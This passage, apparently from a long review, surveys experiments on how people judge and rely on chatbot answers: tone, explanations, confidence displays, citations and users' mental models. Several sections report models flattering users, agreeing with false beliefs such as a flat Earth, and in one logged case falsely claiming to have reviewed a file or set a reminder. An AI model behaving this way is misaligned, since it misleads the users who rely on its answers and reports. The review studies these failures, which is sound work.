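Some participants also saw a warning icon, a button they had to click to check the answer, or a button they could choose to click. The icon alone didn't make people more sceptical. Trust fell only among those who clicked a button, and nearly half of the people who had a choice clicked it. Those who chose to click may have been more doubtful from the start, so the button may not explain all of their scepticism. Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether a conversational style also helps people believe true answers.

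### Length

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) examines how people judge a model's explanations. The researchers showed 301 people answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Chatbot users don't normally see those probabilities.

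One comparison concerned calibration. The researchers sorted the answers into groups by confidence and calculated

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|.

Suppose Anna is 90% confident in 80 of 100 answers, and 60% of those 80 are right. She is 50% confident in the other 20, and half of those are right. Her calibration error is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 0 = 24 percentage points. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, people's calibration error was much larger than the models' own. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people were overconfident.

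The other comparison was of how well confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model and type of question | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
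| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 78% | 59% |

The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but most of it didn't reach the reader.

In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Across the three models, people were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but the extra text didn't help them judge the answer. They scored 54% on the same measure with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

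These models are now old. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right. Most participants also lacked the specialist knowledge to check the explanations. A long explanation may be more useful to Anna if it shows how the chatbot added up her party budget, because she can check each figure against her receipts.

### Warm wording

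In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) changed the tone of a chatbot's answers while keeping the facts the same. They asked 199 people six hard factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The chatbot, based on GPT-4.1, gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. The warm version opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Participants could also search the web.

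The odds that people agreed with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot (*p* = 0.030). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases over-reliance. But the odds of agreeing with a right answer rose almost as much, by a factor of about 1.9 (*p* = 0.057). That result and the result for all answers together (*p* = 0.077) narrowly miss the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The experiment gives weak evidence that warmth makes people agree more overall, and no good evidence that it increases agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones.

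Warmth had no significant effect on how often people found the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. This can happen because someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Warmth also didn't significantly change whether people checked. Checking depended mostly on the person, as 82 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. The difference in tone may also have been too small to matter much, since people rated the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.7.

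### Training a model to be warm

A company may retrain a chatbot to make it friendlier, which can change its accuracy as well as its tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style without changing their meaning. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations and tested them on medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

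The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm models made more mistakes, especially when the user sounded sad or stated a false belief:

| What the user's message included | Additional errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
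| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, but most of these averages from its results are lower. In one example, a user who felt down wrote that they thought the Earth was flat, and the warm model sympathized and agreed.

To test whether any retraining would have done the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on a cold, direct version of the same conversations. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Telling a model to be warm also caused some errors, but fewer and less consistently than retraining it to be warm did.

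Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth is what makes models less accurate. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations of the same kind, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. Training on the original replies lowered accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones, or more. For example, the accuracy of the small model Llama 3.1 8B on questions about common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with either version. They argue that accuracy fell because the training conversations were too unlike the test questions.

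The two control experiments support different conclusions, and it isn't clear why. They had no model in common, and Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations. But another of their experiments suggests that tone matters too. They wrote new training data in two versions. One was warm throughout, while the other was direct for mathematics, firm when the user held a false belief, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. On a test of honesty under pressure, all three models scored 7 to 29 points higher with the varied tone than with constant warmth. However, Llama's score for writing code fell by 11 points with the varied tone. Still, these results suggest that a model can be warm when comforting someone who is grieving and use a different tone to discuss their medication.

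### Flattery

A sycophantic model changes the content of its answer to please the user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined how common this is in advice about personal conflicts. The study used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and the forum had judged every poster in the sample to be in the wrong. On average, 11 AI models approved of the poster's behaviour in 51% of these cases.

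The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. After eight rounds of messages, people whose chatbot had endorsed them felt more strongly that they were in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. Yet they trusted their chatbot more and were 13% more likely to want to use it again.

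Another experiment, with 804 people, varied the content and tone of a reply separately. People read about a conflict and imagined they were the one in the wrong. They then read a flattering or critical reply, written in a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Flattering content made them feel much more justified, while tone had no significant effect on their judgement. So making a chatbot sound less friendly wouldn't solve the problem if it still told users they were right.

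In a third experiment, researchers led some people to believe that a person had written the reply, and others that an AI had. Those who thought it was an AI trusted the writer less, but the flattery influenced them just as much. Flattery also seems to work on questions of fact, since it was the tactic most closely linked to persuasion in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

Cheng and colleagues compared approval only with disapproval, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. The forum's verdict may also reflect the values of its users, although the researchers got similar results with other human judges.

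Newer models still flatter people. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them on 390 scenarios and found that the rate of sycophantic failures ranged from 26% of scenarios for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of the failures the test identified, 94% came after the model's first reply. So Anna could get a balanced first answer about a quarrel, then a flattering one after she argues her side.

### How approval becomes flattery

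Human ratings during training can favour flattery as well as confident guesses, because they show whether people liked an answer but not whether they liked it for being right. Suppose a neighbour complained about the music at Anna's party, and she asks a chatbot who was right. One answer calls the neighbour unreasonable, and another suggests that Anna apologize for not warning him. If Anna and most people like her prefer the first answer, training will make such answers more common, even if nobody at the company wants a flattering model.

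Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study rated the quality of flattering replies about 9% to 15% higher, and often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Training a model on such ratings would therefore reward flattery. A company that tracks how often people return would have little commercial reason to remove it.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it had made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. This is the company's own explanation, but it fits the experiments, where people liked the flattering replies at the time and became less willing to repair their relationships.

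### Companions and human-like language

Describing a model as a companion changes people's beliefs about it more than their reliance on it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), people watched either a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or no video. In the first study, with 470 people, those who saw the companion video attributed more mental abilities, such as having intentions, to the models. But they trusted the models' answers less than people who saw the tool video did (4.3 compared with 4.8 out of 7).

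In the second study, 604 people answered factual questions with a model's help. They agreed with the model 76.6% of the time after the companion video and 75.8% after no video, a difference that was not significant. The machine video helped slightly, as people who saw it agreed with answers that contradicted themselves 57% of the time, compared with an average of 62% across all groups.

The words journalists use for AI may matter even less. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 815 people articles to read. Some articles described how AI models "think", while others described the same systems in terms of mechanisms. The wording had little or no effect on people's views about matters such as AI safety and jobs. Separate articles warning about AI's dangers did change people's views, so the experiment could detect a shift.

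Both studies tested the effect of what other people say about AI, and only over a single session. Neither tested a chatbot that calls itself a friend or claims to have missed the user, and months of such conversations might have a larger effect.

### Would a colder chatbot be better?

A warm manner may have benefits that these experiments didn't measure. In Bean and colleagues' medical study, many people didn't give the model all the symptoms it needed. A friendly, patient chatbot might encourage someone to mention an embarrassing symptom or to ask again when they don't understand an explanation. This is plausible, but testing it would require an experiment that compares how much people disclose and understand with each tone.

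A flat tone may also make people trust right answers less. If warmth raises agreement with right and wrong answers by similar amounts, as Yazan and colleagues' figures suggest, removing warmth would make people reject more of both. A flat tone could then do more harm than good in a chatbot that is usually right.

In the *FIGS* tests, instructing models to be strictly factual reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made them fail more often to support users who deserved it. For example, if Anna took a drunk guest's car keys and asks whether she did the right thing, the accurate answer is also reassuring. About half of the new failures were severe. Even without the instruction, the least sycophantic model, Grok 4.6, failed most often to give deserved support, in 26% of the 110 scenarios that called for it.

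Developers ask for both warmth and honesty in their published guidelines. Ibrahim and colleagues quote OpenAI's February 2025 guidelines as calling for "empathetic" and "engaging" models, and a 2024 Anthropic document as aiming for a "warm relationship" with users. OpenAI also tells the model in its guidelines not to flatter users, and to give the same facts however someone phrases a question. OpenAI had these rules in place when it released the flattering update two months later, so a written rule doesn't guarantee how a model will behave.

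Anna can test a chatbot's advice by describing the quarrel about the music in two new chats, giving the same facts from her own point of view in one and from her neighbour's in the other. If the chatbot supports whoever is asking, she can't use its approval to judge who was right.

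## Which aids help people catch errors?

The designers of Anna's chatbot could add aids to its answer about her marquee, such as a confidence score, a link to the council's website, an explanation or a reminder to check. Any of these might stop her from following a wrong answer but might also put her off a right one. In experiments, links to accurate sources have worked best, although most people never open them. Explanations mostly make people more likely to agree with the answer, whether or not it is right.

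To judge an aid, we need to know both the share of right answers that people keep and the share of wrong answers that they reject. Suppose Anna keeps 80% of right answers and rejects 30% of wrong ones. With a warning on the screen, she keeps 70% and rejects 40%. She catches more errors, but she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because she now accepts ten percentage points fewer of both. If the chatbot is right 90 times out of 100, the warning leads her to reject nine more right answers and one more wrong one.

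Let *e* be the chatbot's error rate, *g* the rise in the share of wrong answers rejected, and *h* the fall in the share of right answers kept. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the aid leaves her better off when

*e* × *g* > (1 − *e*) × *h*, that is, when *e* > *h* / (*g* + *h*).

In this example, more than half the answers would have to be wrong. An aid that raises both numbers helps at any error rate. The rule assumes that someone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one, which is true for yes-or-no questions but often not for others.

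### "I'm not sure, but..."

The simplest confidence indicator is a phrase in the answer itself. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from an invented search engine that was right half the time, and they could also open its links or search the web. In one group, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal versions such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers placed these hedges at random, so they did not indicate whether an answer was right.

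| Type of hedge | Right answers kept, without and with the hedge | Wrong answers rejected, without and with the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 92% and 89% | 44% and 52% |
| Impersonal | 95% and 83% | 33% and 48% |

By the rule above, the first-person hedge helps more than it hurts when more than about 26% of answers are wrong, and the impersonal hedge does when more than about 43% are. These thresholds are rough because the figures behind them come from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that a chatbot shouldn't hedge every answer. If a chatbot were right 95% of the time and put "I'm not sure" on every answer, people would lose about three right answers out of every 100 and avoid fewer than 0.5 wrong ones on average.

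People can't use random hedges to work out which answers to doubt, so the gains probably came from extra checking. People said they had done their own web search for 34% of the answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of those without. A chatbot that hedged mainly when it was likely to be wrong could help people catch more errors.

Even with hedges, the search engine didn't help people answer more accurately. People who had no access to it got 74% of the questions right, compared with 73% in the first-person group, 68% in the impersonal group and 64% in the group that saw no hedges. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system (2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 without hedges), which gives companies a reason to leave them out.

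### What does "85% confident" mean?

A percentage looks more exact than a phrase, but people disagree about what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users, who all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was. They understood confidence in several ways, and some switched between meanings in the same interview. If Anna's chatbot marked its answer about the permit "85% confident", she could take this to mean that:

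- there is a 15% chance that she needs a permit after all;
- about 85% of the statements in the answer are correct;
- about 85% of the answer comes from the source it cites;
- the system has already checked the answer for her.

With the first meaning, she should phone the council, because at a 15% error rate the call would cost £5 and save her an average of £24. With the second, she has to find out which statements are wrong. With the last, she would do nothing. One interviewee assumed this last meaning, reasoning that a very confident AI had "double-checked". Warren and colleagues used 85% as their example of high confidence, so a plain "high confidence" label could discourage a worthwhile call.

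They then showed 5,151 American chatbot users one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about a physics problem, the dose of a blood-pressure drug or how to care for a snake plant. Some answers were badly wrong, such as advice to water the plant every day. Each screenshot had a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, source icons with a sentence about how far the sources agreed, or no indicator.

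Differences between the indicators were small. People who saw a high-confidence message rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and those who saw a low-confidence message rated it at 3.62. Right answers also scored 3.77, and wrong ones 3.62. The researchers had assigned the messages without regard to whether the answers were right, yet the messages affected ratings as much as correctness did.

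The type of indicator stopped affecting trust once people learned whether the answer was right. This doesn't count heavily against the indicators, since people don't need a confidence score once they know whether an answer is right. However, trust fell more after a high-confidence message than after a low-confidence one, by an average of 0.57 points compared with 0.41. Participants only rated a screenshot, so the experiment can't show whether any indicator would have helped them reject wrong answers or keep right ones.

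People may not use confidence scores much. In a survey of 1,000 American users, 95% said they checked chatbot answers at least some of the time. They mostly searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common methods.

### Scores for answers, colours for words

One score for a whole answer can't show Anna which sentence to doubt. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether showing uncertainty in more detail helps. They gave 192 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, with answers from GPT-4o mini that were right half the time. One group saw no information about uncertainty. Another saw a bar showing the model's estimate of its uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw uncertain words in red, with darker shades for greater uncertainty.

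Without an uncertainty display, people kept 83% of the right answers and rejected 48% of the wrong ones. They kept 77% and rejected 45% with the bar, and kept 89% and rejected 43% with coloured words. The coloured words significantly increased agreement overall but didn't make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. None of the displays improved accuracy. The researchers deliberately used the model's uncertainty estimates without correcting them, so better estimates might have produced better results.

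Another problem with coloured words is that the colours came from the probability the model assigned to each word, not the probability that a statement was true. A model may split probability between "big" and "large" when the fact is certain, or assign high probability to the words of a popular misconception. Some participants found the colours a useful guide to what needed checking, while others called them "visual noise".

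Factuality highlights show how well each part of an answer matches a source. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) tested several designs with 208 people in two experiments. People preferred a version that coloured every phrase on a scale from red (false) to green (true), and said it made checking easier than plain text did. In the first experiment, the answer listed Beyoncé's films and was about half wrong.

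The highlights also raised people's trust in the system, although the answer hadn't changed. This may be reasonable, because a system that marks its errors is more useful than one that doesn't. But Do and colleagues wrote the scores by hand and told people to assume that the source was correct. Automatic scores would contain mistakes. The researchers also measured ratings, not how many errors people caught.

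### Good reasons for wrong answers

A language model can write a convincing case for a false claim. For an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) took hard factual questions with two possible answers and asked ChatGPT to explain, separately, why each answer was correct. ChatGPT wrote a fluent paragraph for both the right answer and the wrong one. The 308 participants rated the two kinds of explanation equally good, at about 5.5 out of 7.

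Each participant saw some answers alone, some with an explanation, some with three links to sources and some with both:

| What people saw | Right answers kept | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 22% |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Links | 73% | 32% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 23% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. If a chatbot is usually right, agreeing more can still improve people's results, but it doesn't help them catch errors. Explanations may also discourage further questions. When answers had no links, about 70% of people said they would ask a follow-up question if the answer had no explanation, and 28% if it had one.

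This is because an explanation of this kind gives reasons for an answer without testing it, and may not describe how the model arrived at it. If the chatbot tells Anna that her marquee needs no permit "because it is a temporary structure on a residential street", the reason sounds relevant whether or not the council has such a rule.

An explanation can still reveal an error if it contradicts itself. One wrong answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes the share about half. People rejected 30% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 17% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, so the questions may have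 differed in other ways. Still, it's worth Anna's time to check whether the statements in an explanation can all be true together.

A fourth group in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment saw the answer as a diagram, with the main claim in one box and arguments for and against it in connected boxes, each with its own uncertainty. This is the closest test of the reasoning summaries that many chatbots show. The group kept 82% of right answers and rejected 48% of wrong ones, almost the same as people who saw no uncertainty.

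However, they checked less. They clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without a display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence. But the diagram came from the same model as the answer, so it could share the answer's mistakes.

### Links that people don't open

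In Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment, links were the only addition that clearly raised both numbers. The researchers took the links from the search-based chatbot Perplexity and found them relevant and generally accurate, even when the answer was wrong. People who opened a link could therefore see that it conflicted with a wrong answer. In written comments, 45 participants said they had rejected answers because of such conflicts.

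Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When a wrong answer came with links, participants rejected it 37% of the time after clicking and 24% of the time without clicking. Part of this difference may exist because more careful people probably click more. Links can't help people catch a mistake if the linked page repeats it, and answers in saved records of chatbot conversations usually have no links.

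Links helped people catch errors, but adding an explanation removed most of that benefit. People rejected 32% of wrong answers when they saw only links and 23% when they also saw an explanation. A chatbot answer with three paragraphs and links at the end may therefore be more convincing but not much easier to check.

A link can also raise trust just by being there. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Each group's answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some groups' citations linked to relevant web pages, while others' linked to pages the software had found for other people's questions.

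Citations raised trust even when they were random, though relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one. The software found the "relevant" pages by searching Google after the model had written its answer, so they weren't the model's sources. A citation in the right place doesn't prove that the model used the page or that the page supports the claim.

In a study by Ding and colleagues, participants could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over it, but did so for only 193 of 1,976 answers with citations. They trusted those 193 answers less than the ones they didn't check. Checking may have lowered their trust, or people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answers about as much as answers without citations. The researchers didn't record whether the answers were right,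 so lower trust could have been a mistake in some cases.

Longer answers pose another problem, because a link may support one claim in a paragraph but not the next. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built PaperTrail, a program that splits an answer into separate claims and matches each to evidence in scientific papers. It marks unsupported claims and shows what the answer left out. The researchers asked 26 NASA scientists and engineers to edit two model-written texts about Mars missions, each about 300 words long. Each person used PaperTrail for one text and a chatbot with ordinary source links for the other.

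PaperTrail lowered trust in the model from 4.2 to 3.7 out of 7, but people didn't edit more. With PaperTrail, the final texts were 75% similar to the model's drafts by the researchers' measure, compared with 73% with ordinary links. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use. They had been advised to spend about 20 minutes on each text, and the researchers think the extra information was too much work under time pressure.

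The measure counted changed words, whether or not the changes were improvements. People might have used PaperTrail to make fewer but better corrections, or they might have noticed problems and left them in. The results show only that lower trust didn't lead to more editing.

### Answering first, waiting and warnings

Designers can make it harder to accept an answer without thinking, rather than adding information. Features that do this, called cognitive forcing functions, include asking people to answer first, delaying the advice and leaving out a direct recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reported that such features can reduce over-reliance on AI.

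*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three aids for language model users on 400 people. Everyone first answered two difficult questions from an American law-school entrance test, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Half the advice was right. Some people got the ordinary advice. The rest got it with a standing reminder to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or without the final answer, which they had to work out from the argument themselves.

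The table covers only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice, as in Schemmer and colleagues' measure of reliance:

| Type of advice | Right advice taken | Wrong advice resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% |
| With a standing reminder | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the final answer left out | 58% | 63% |

If people took right and wrong advice equally often, the two figures would add up to 100%. They add up to 110% for ordinary advice, 127% with the reminder, 114% with highlights and 121% with the answer left out. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between taking right and wrong advice (*p* = 0.04). The other two aids made people significantly more likely to resist wrong advice, but people also seemed to take less right advice.

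Leaving out the answer would help only if the chatbot were wrong in more than about 30% of the disagreements. In Anna's 100 questions about organizing events, the chatbot was wrong in 25% of its disagreements with her. If the same threshold applied to her, leaving out its answers would do slightly more harm than good.

The reminder had helped in the first task, but none of the aids clearly improved people's judgement in a second, in which they estimated the number of beans or sweets in a jar. Leaving out the model's final number made people resist bad advice more often (43% of cases, compared with 15%) but use good advice less often (67%, compared with 91%). They had to finish the model's calculation to get its estimate, and some may not have bothered.

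A standing reminder takes almost no effort to add, but one good result on two test questions is weak evidence that it works. People may stop noticing a message that appears under every answer. The evidence on warnings from Blanchard and colleagues' review and Liao and Sundar's experiment is no more encouraging.

Highlighted words made people more cautious in Bo and colleagues' experiment but more accepting in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment. This may be because Bo and colleagues' participants had already chosen an answer, and a few red words gave them a reason to keep it. Villavicencio and colleagues' participants may have had no answer of their own and assumed the unmarked words were reliable. This explanation is a guess, since the tasks and highlights also differed.

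Bo and colleagues can't show whether answering first helps, because every participant did. Anna could still try it when she knows something about the subject, since it would show her where she and the chatbot disagree. Bo and colleagues didn't test delays either, though they cite earlier research in which waiting for advice affected people's behaviour. More time doesn't guarantee better decisions. On the law-school questions, the reminder worked best of the three aids and added the least time.

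On the same questions, people's confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or ignored the advice than when they had made the right choice.

### Is a caught error worth the trouble?

Suppose Anna asks a chatbot 100 questions like those in Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment, and it gets 90 right. Based on their figures, adding links to plain answers would lead her to keep about 5.6 more right answers and reject one more wrong one. This would take her about 22 extra minutes, or a little over three minutes for each additional correct answer. That is worth the time for questions about permits and deposits, but not for a film quiz. If she cared only about catching errors, she would catch one more in those 22 minutes.

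People don't always prefer the aids that help them catch errors. In the same experiment, participants rated wrong answers with an explanation and links 5.4 out of 7 for how well they were justified, but rated right answers without either only 2.6. Bo and colleagues' participants found advice less helpful when it came with any of the three aids, including the reminder that had improved their decisions. A company that chose its design based on user ratings would probably add explanations and leave out warnings.

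The table compares the same kind of answer with and without each aid. Changes are in percentage points, and many are too uncertain to count as established effects.

| Aid | Right answers kept | Wrong answers rejected | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but..." | −3 | +8 | People want to use the system less | Moderate: one experiment, exploratory analysis |
| "It's not clear, but..." | −12 | +15 | About 23 seconds per question | Moderate: same experiment |
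| Confidence labels and percentages | Not measured | Not measured | People disagree about their meaning | Weak: large experiment, but only ratings |
| Uncertainty bar for the whole answer | −6 | −3 | People feel less sure of their own answers | Weak: one experiment, no clear effect |
| Highlighted uncertain words | +6 or −14 | −6 or +18 | Distraction | Weak: two experiments with opposite results |
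| Factuality colours | Not measured | Not measured | Needs a reliable source and accurate scores | Weak: only ratings |
| Explanation | +11 | −5 | Fewer follow-up questions | Fairly strong: one large experiment, in line with earlier research |
| Diagram of the reasoning | −1 | 0 | Less outside checking | Weak: one experiment |
| Links to accurate sources | +6 | +10 | 11 to 30 seconds per question | Moderate: one large experiment with good sources |
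| Explanation and links | +13 | +1 | 15 to 33 seconds per question | Moderate: same experiment |
| Claims matched to evidence | Not measured | Not measured | Harder to use | Weak: 26 people, no count of errors caught |
| Standing reminder to verify | +5 | +12 | Almost none, but it may wear off | Weak: worked on one task out of two |
| Final answer left out | −8 | +19 | Much more time and effort | Moderate for resisting wrong advice, weak for the loss of right advice |
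| Answering first or waiting | Not measured separately | Not measured separately | Time on every question | Weak for chatbots: mainly research on other kinds of AI |

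## What do users think a model can do, and how can they learn?

A link or a warning helps Anna judge an answer she already has. Before that, she has to decide whether to ask the chatbot at all. That decision depends on her mental model, which is her working idea of what the chatbot can do and how it does it.

Most people know what chatbots are for. In a survey of 2,301 American adults analysed in *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026), 86% correctly said that chatbots write text and answer questions. People are less clear about how chatbots do this. In interviews for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, Americans and Indians lacked words for the process and spoke of chatbots "thinking" and "reading".

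### Judging a model like a person

If a colleague can solve a difficult tax problem, we can assume they can also add up a bill. People draw similar conclusions about language models, but are less often right. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied these conclusions using 79 sets of test questions in fields such as law, literature and mathematics. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could change their estimate. They made 18,972 such judgements.

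For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing how a model did on one did not change people's estimates of how it would do on the other. When people did generalize, they could be badly wrong. Some became more confident that a model could do a sum after seeing that it had solved an economics problem, but Llama 2 solved the problem and got the sum wrong. It also worked out the players' positions in one football puzzle but failed an almost identical one.

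Gaps like these can make a more capable model the worse choice. Suppose one chatbot can do only arithmetic, while a stronger one can also do advanced calculus but not basic calculus. Someone who tries the stronger chatbot on arithmetic and advanced calculus may trust it with basic calculus too. If they then ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong. The weaker chatbot would make no mistakes, because they would use it only for arithmetic.

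To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues trained a program to predict people's expectations and compared its predictions with the answers of eight models. Let *b* be the expected chance that an answer is right, and let *y* be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each question then scores

*y* × *b* + *α* × (1 − *y*) × (1 − *b*),

where *α* is the weight of a mistake. Someone with a given *α* should use the model only when *b* is at least *α* / (1 + *α*), the same kind of threshold as in Horvitz's rule. With equal weights, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight (0.569) and the small model Alpaca the worst (0.466). When mistakes counted 99 times as much, which corresponds to a 99% threshold, GPT-4 came last (0.379) and Alpaca first (0.392).

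That reversal shows only that people would find GPT-4's mistakes slightly harder to anticipate, not that relying on GPT-4 would leave them worse off overall. With so much weight on mistakes, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. The researchers also scaled each model's score by the highest score it could have reached, which removes most of the benefit of making fewer mistakes.

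Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people guess wrong because they expect AI to struggle with whatever people find hard. ChatGPT solved 82% of 414 school mathematics problems, while people solved 67%. ChatGPT was no more likely to fail the problems that people found hard, but the 911 participants who predicted its results expected it to do worse on them. They also lost more confidence when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

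This way of judging can make people abandon a good model. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot that was usually accurate. Some answers were reasonable misunderstandings, such as explaining where to install a car seat when someone had asked which brand to buy. Others were odd, such as recommending baby food in reply to the same question. Afterwards, 49% of those who saw the reasonable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the odd ones. Both kinds of answer were equally useless, and an odd mistake is weaker evidence about a chatbot's other answers than it would be about a person's.

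Those experiments used models that are now old. A newer test, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. When they could read the model's explanation of its first answer, their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the test doesn't measure how well people predict current models. Current models are still uneven, though, and *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that even a model that is very good on average is hard to use well if people can't tell where it is reliable.

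### Asking for abilities the chatbot lacks

Users can also be wrong about the software around the model, such as whether it can open a web page. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, searched for such mistakes in 11,429 WildChat conversations that contained Python code. WildChat's chatbot could only read and write text. It couldn't access the web, run code or remember earlier conversations.

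The researchers found 450 conversations, about 4%, in which a request assumed an ability the chatbot lacked. These were the most common:

| What the request assumed | Conversations | Share with an explicit refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Opening web pages | 221 | 25% |
| Calculating like a calculator | 85 | 26% |
| Running code | 84 | 36% |
| Producing pictures, sound or other files | 62 | 63% |

Far fewer users assumed that the chatbot remembered earlier conversations (8), could use their computer (7) or knew about the latest software (6). The real totals are probably higher, because a language model screened the conversations first and may have missed some. But some users may have been testing the chatbot or pasting in homework without reading it closely.

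The chatbot explicitly refused in only 31% of the 450 conversations. In others it added a caveat, or wrote a program for the user to run instead. Sometimes it claimed to have done things it hadn't. It told one user that it had reviewed a file on the website GitHub, though it couldn't open the file. When another user asked for a reminder to call someone in two days, it said it had set one, so that user might have missed the call.

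People seem to learn more from a clear failure than from a plausible answer. O'Brien and colleagues identified users roughly by their internet addresses. Of the addresses that sent a request to open a web page, 18% sent another in a different conversation. None repeated a request for a picture, which a text-only chatbot can't easily fake. But people who didn't get their picture may simply have stopped using the chatbot, so we can't tell from the logs whether they learned anything.

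### Limits that no longer apply

The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024. Many chatbots can now search the web, run code, make pictures and save notes about the user, so many of the same requests would now succeed. Someone who learned in 2023 that chatbots can't open links may now make the opposite mistake and paste whole pages into the chat. Jahani and colleagues found a similar problem when they ran prompts written for an old image generator on its successor.

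Official advice can also be out of date. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) examined publishers' AI policies as of April 2026. One policy warned that some models give an incomplete picture because their training stopped at a certain date. Lin points out that this leaves out whether the product can look up newer information and how anyone checks it.

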